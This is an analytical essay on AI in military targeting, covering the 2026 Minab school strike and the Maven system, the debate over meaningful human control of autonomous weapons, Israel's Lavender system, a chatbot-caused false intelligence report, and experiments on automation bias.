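On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the attackers had used highly accurate guided munitions and that these had not gone astray.

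The designation was wrong. The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base next door, but satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. The building was still on an American target list, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), and one person familiar with the strike told the newspaper that it was listed as a factory. A preliminary military inquiry found that officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report carried in Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Investigators also learned that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that the note went unheeded because the military's systems did not communicate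 with one another, according to the technology news site The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times.

These accounts rely largely on unnamed officials, though they are consistent with the satellite images and with one another. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The US government has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, so its conclusion need not mean that anyone knew the building was a school. People can aim deliberately at a building and be wrong about what it is, which is the failure that Suchman's distinction describes.

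AI's part in the strike is much harder to determine. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 sources of data. Software marks possible targets with yellow boxes, and the user picks one, compares the aircraft or missiles that could reach it and orders the strike from the same screen. A language model, Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike, helps analysts search and summarise the material.

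CSIS says Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. The Decoder says the software suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. These are different claims, because a system can help strike a target that people chose years ago. Even if Maven did suggest targets, it may not have suggested this one. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the building had not already been on a list, and warned against assuming that Maven was involved.

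Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, goes further. His sources blame the people who compiled the target list, and he argues that software comparing old and new satellite images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the disaster. He is probably right about prevention, because somebody failed to update a record about a building, and computers are good at checking records. Minab doesn't fit Suchman's account in this respect, since there is no sign that anyone inferred a threat from patterns of behaviour.

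Maven may still have contributed by increasing the number of targets. If it raised that number tenfold, the military might have struck only about 100 targets on the first day without it. The school might not have been among them, or the staff might have had time to look again. This is an inference, and nobody has published the evidence that would test it. But three people who know how the military vets targets told the Post that the speed and scale of the campaign may have kept older targets from being rechecked. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, and cites an exercise in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That measures how fast a small staff can work, but not how often they are right about what they are hitting. A smaller staff also has fewer people who might remember that there is a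 school at the site.

Some likely causes have nothing to do with AI. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme for reducing civilian harm, which called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. According to a CNN investigation cited in Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*, the military added targets in Iran to the strike list even though senior officers had received messages saying that the intelligence on them was years old and "needed to be re-vetted".

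Nobody has said publicly who approved the strike on the school or what that person saw. If the screen showed a Revolutionary Guard facility with precise coordinates, checking the strike against the record would have revealed nothing wrong. To learn who was in the building, the approving officer would have had to doubt the record and have time to check other sources.

The military has since tried to build some of that doubt into the software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of a Bloomberg report of September 2026, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information and strengthened its checks on planned targets. These changes address the failure at Minab more directly than better missiles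 would, and Suchman's argument gives no reason to oppose them. But Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases or remove a target by itself. A flag will protect a school only if someone with the authority to remove the school from the target list acts on it. If CNN's account is right, senior officers had a warning before the war began.

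## How well does the argument stand up to its critics and to the record of AI-assisted strikes?

The case for letting machines do more of the killing rests on how badly people do it. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that when it comes to obeying the laws of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution". He says critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps anger under control. Decades of psychological research show that real people stick to first impressions, look for evidence that confirms what they already think and stereotype strangers, and that stress and lack of sleep distort their judgement. Heller therefore expects war without human control to cause fewer unnecessary deaths.

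He also denies that an autonomous weapon decides whom to kill. It follows targeting rules that people programmed, so whenever it kills, a human has already decided to kill. If he is right, it makes no sense to object that only humans may make that decision.

Schwarz and Renic, replying in the same journal, agree that the machine doesn't decide in the way a person does, but they object that it takes over a role that used to rest on a person's judgement. Because Heller admits that nobody can know in advance every target such a weapon will attack, they doubt that setting the rules is the same as deciding, in the moment, to kill. Heller had pointed to "reconnaissance by fire", in which troops shoot at a place rather than at anyone they have identified. Schwarz and Renic answer that a soldier who doesn't know who is there still understands what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility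 for it.

This claim about agency doesn't depend on how good the machines are, because even a weapon that never hit a civilian would understand nothing about death. For the same reason, the claim is not evidence that the machines would kill more people. In the article that closes the exchange, Heller asks what the moral argument against a weapon is if its unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than a soldier's predictable ones.

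Schwarz and Renic have no good answer if machines kill fewer civilians per attack and everything else stays the same. If soldiers would kill ten bystanders in an attack and a machine would kill five, anyone who insists on using soldiers has to justify the five extra deaths. But an army with such machines may also attack more often. If it attacks three times as often and each attack kills half as many civilians, total civilian deaths rise by half. In his 2023 article, Heller says the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is a related one, that they would make it easier for democracies to go to war, though he adds that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect.

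Another objection, which Shany (2025) suggests in *Programmed to Obey*, is that strict compliance with the laws of war could itself put autonomous weapons at odds with the humanitarian ethos behind those laws. The laws permit a good deal of killing that they don't require, which leaves soldiers free to show the mercy that Schwarz values. Heller thinks that stress and anger do far more harm in combat than compassion does good. He may be right on balance, but that depends on how soldiers behave, which probably varies from one army to another.

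### What a better machine would change

Schwarz and Renic also make claims about the technology itself, but most of the work they cite is too old to be much use in judging a weapon built in 2026. They cite a 2020 review for the claim that computer vision has difficulty with bad weather, changing viewpoints and the variety of human movement. For the difficulty of recognising violent action, they cite a 2024 paper that reports a shortage of training data. They also point to disappointing results from medical AI, including IBM's Watson.

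Heller's evidence was also weak. Schwarz and Renic traced one of his figures, 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects, to a company's own material. Another, nearly 95 per cent certainty in identifying weapons, came from a promotional video for a scanner meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels.

An accuracy figure of 95 per cent can mislead even when it is correct. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 people in a district are armed, and that a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of the armed people and 95 per cent of the unarmed ones. It flags 95 armed people and 495 unarmed ones, so only about one in six of the people it flags is armed. At 99.5 per cent, it flags about 100 armed people and 50 unarmed ones, so about two in three are armed. Because a small gain in accuracy can make this much difference, objections based on the technology of 2020 need checking again. The better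 detector is still wrong about 50 people, and someone who carries a gun may not be a fighter.

Schwarz and Renic's worry about unfamiliar conditions has held up better, because an enemy will try to create them. Heller replies, fairly, that soldiers have the same problem, since no exercise can expose them to a realistic fear of death. He also says much of the law depends on what is visible, such as a uniform or a white flag, so recognising surrender mostly means recognising objects. He allows exceptions, such as a case of two boys playing with toy guns.

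The philosopher Miller (2025) argues that the exceptions are more fundamental, because a computer can't respond to innocence or mercy as such, only to physical stand-ins for them, such as the colour of a uniform or the distance between figures. Those stand-ins may work well in trenches where civilians left the area long ago, but they work badly in a city where fighters dress like everyone else.

Heller concedes much of this. His test is whether a weapon can obey the law at least as well as human soldiers in a particular kind of combat, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He expects machines to pass fairly soon in the air and at sea, but says they may take decades to pass in close fighting in dense cities, or may never do so. So his defence doesn't cover urban combat, where the question is most urgent.

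### Does the standard amount to a ban?

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, objects that some versions of meaningful human control are a "ban in disguise". His main targets are Human Rights Watch and Article 36, whose co-founder Richard Moyes coined the term "meaningful human control". Both groups have asked for human control over individual attacks. No weapon that selects its own targets can meet that demand, and neither can many missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. Wood cites Schwarz's 2021 article only as one of several works that make meaningful human control a condition of using autonomous weapons.

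Wood's alternative, like designed-in control, puts the human judgement before the attack. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell a tank from a car, but can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it only at night when farmers are indoors, and can set it to switch off after an hour. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them, and argues that control belongs in the policy loop.

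This works well for tanks, but Wood requires very little for control to count as meaningful. He says someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is merely using it criminally. By that standard, almost anyone who understands a weapon controls it, and Schwarz was asking for more. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith, and he rules out weapons that keep learning in the field.

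Schwarz probably wouldn't mind if her standard amounted to a ban on AI weapons that hunt people. She is vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Renic is also a member. In 2021 she already doubted that operators of AI weapons could meet her conditions. She and Renic accept in "Crimes of Dispassion" that some systems are unobjectionable, so her position doesn't require a ban on every missile defence. The objection that her standard amounts to a ban is a bigger problem for governments that endorse meaningful control as a compromise between a ban and no rules. Miller shows that a compromise is possible, since he treats control as a matter of degree. He would prohibit weapons with no human in the loop but allow some that a person supervises, depending on their range, their firepower and how close civilians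 are.

A ban on autonomous weapons would do nothing about AI targeting support, and Wood comes close to agreeing with Schwarz about such support. He argues that it often encourages people to hand their will over, and that those who simply defer to it become "cogs in a machine, meat-robots pressing buttons". He thinks an autonomous weapon can extend a person's will, because the person has to think through the whole attack beforehand. On this view, an autonomous weapon may be under better human control than an AI-generated target list that an officer signs.

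### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Renic and Schwarz discussed such lists in December 2023 in "Inhuman-in-the-Loop", a post for the law blog Opinio Juris. Reporters had just described the Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes buildings to bomb. Renic and Schwarz argued that AI targeting erodes moral restraint even when a human stays in the loop.

Four months later, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published a much more detailed account in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew that about 10 per cent of the system's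 identifications were wrong. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's description of the people involved as a "rubber stamp".

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it. Outsiders would need the approval records to know whether that happened, and the army hasn't published them.

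If the officers' figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so this isn't a count of the dead. The error rate also came from the army's own check of a sample, so it depends on whom the army counted as a militant. But checking that the target is a man would catch very few of these mistakes. According to Abraham's sources, the people wrongly marked included police officers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name.

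The software made it possible to produce a long list of names quickly, but commanders decided how fast to act on it. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes per name, the job would take roughly 6,200 hours, or just over three working weeks for 50 officers. A large army could have found 50 officers. This account fits Schwarz's worry about speed, though it puts more of the blame on the commanders than on the machine. The extra minutes would have helped only if the officers had something to look at besides the score.

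The American figure that Schwarz and Renic use against Heller comes from Bloomberg, which reported in February 2024 that someone using Maven could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Bloomberg put the rate without Maven at 30 an hour, or one every two minutes, so approvals were already quick before the software was introduced.

A 45-second review of a target is alarming if nobody else has looked at it. But if analysts have studied an airfield for weeks, lawyers have reviewed the plan, and a commander only has to confirm that nothing has changed, the judgement has already been made and a short final look does not weaken it. An essay published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues more generally that human control extends beyond any single engagement to all the structures people create to manage a war.

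The checks made before an approval therefore matter more than how long the approval took. Somebody must have examined this particular target, recently enough and without simply relying on the same score. On the officers' account, Lavender fails this test because the army checked a sample of the system's output and then trusted the system for everyone else. At Minab, people had examined the site, but the military used a record that was years out of date. Nobody outside the military knows whether the 80 approvals an hour meet the test. An army could test its own approvals by adding a few targets it knows to be wrong to the list during exercises and counting how many the officers reject.

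### The Chinese ship

An incident during this year's war with Iran involved an error at an earlier stage. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN in September that a false report had circulated across the US military in the spring, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, and officials discovered the error only shortly before the operation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. One of them believed the episode "almost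 started a war", and military planes were already in the air, according to Keating.

Keating calls this a textbook case of automation bias. That goes a little further than the evidence, since CNN's account doesn't make clear how the analyst used the chatbot or how anyone found the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers never questioned where their data came from, with or without AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

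The case partly supports both sides. A false claim got past the analyst, and the military trusted it enough to launch aircraft. The people who received the report had no obvious reason to suspect a chatbot's mistake, because it reached them as intelligence. But somebody caught it, as defenders of layered human control would predict. Preparing to board a ship takes time, which gave someone a chance to look again. There is much less chance to catch a mistake when an officer approves a target in 45 seconds and the strike follows soon afterwards.

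### Deference in experiments

Experiments can isolate excessive deference to AI in a way that the record of strikes can't, because the researchers know when the advice is wrong. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) provides the broadest baseline, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to defer too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that education may help, but people who already know a lot about AI may also differ from others in many other ways, and a short course might only move a sceptical officer into the group that defers too much.

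Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied something closer to a decision to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, more than 500 people played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and choose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

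A physical robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and the most humanlike version earned only modestly more trust than the least humanlike. Neither study tested whether military training or more time to decide would protect a real operator. Most participants were civilians with nothing at stake, and soldiers might be more careful, or more used to following instructions.

When people see the advice does seem to matter. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues had participants judge defendants in criminal cases with advice from a supposed AI. Wrong advice harmed their judgements more when they saw it before forming their own view than when they saw it afterwards. That suggests a simple change to targeting software, which is to make the officer record a judgement before seeing the software's recommendation.

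Committing to an answer first would not be enough alone. Holbrook's participants did that too, and they still deferred to the robot when it contradicted them. They had seen each picture only briefly, so they had nothing to check the robot's answer against. An officer who sees a name and a score is in much the same position, and would also need independent evidence about the person.
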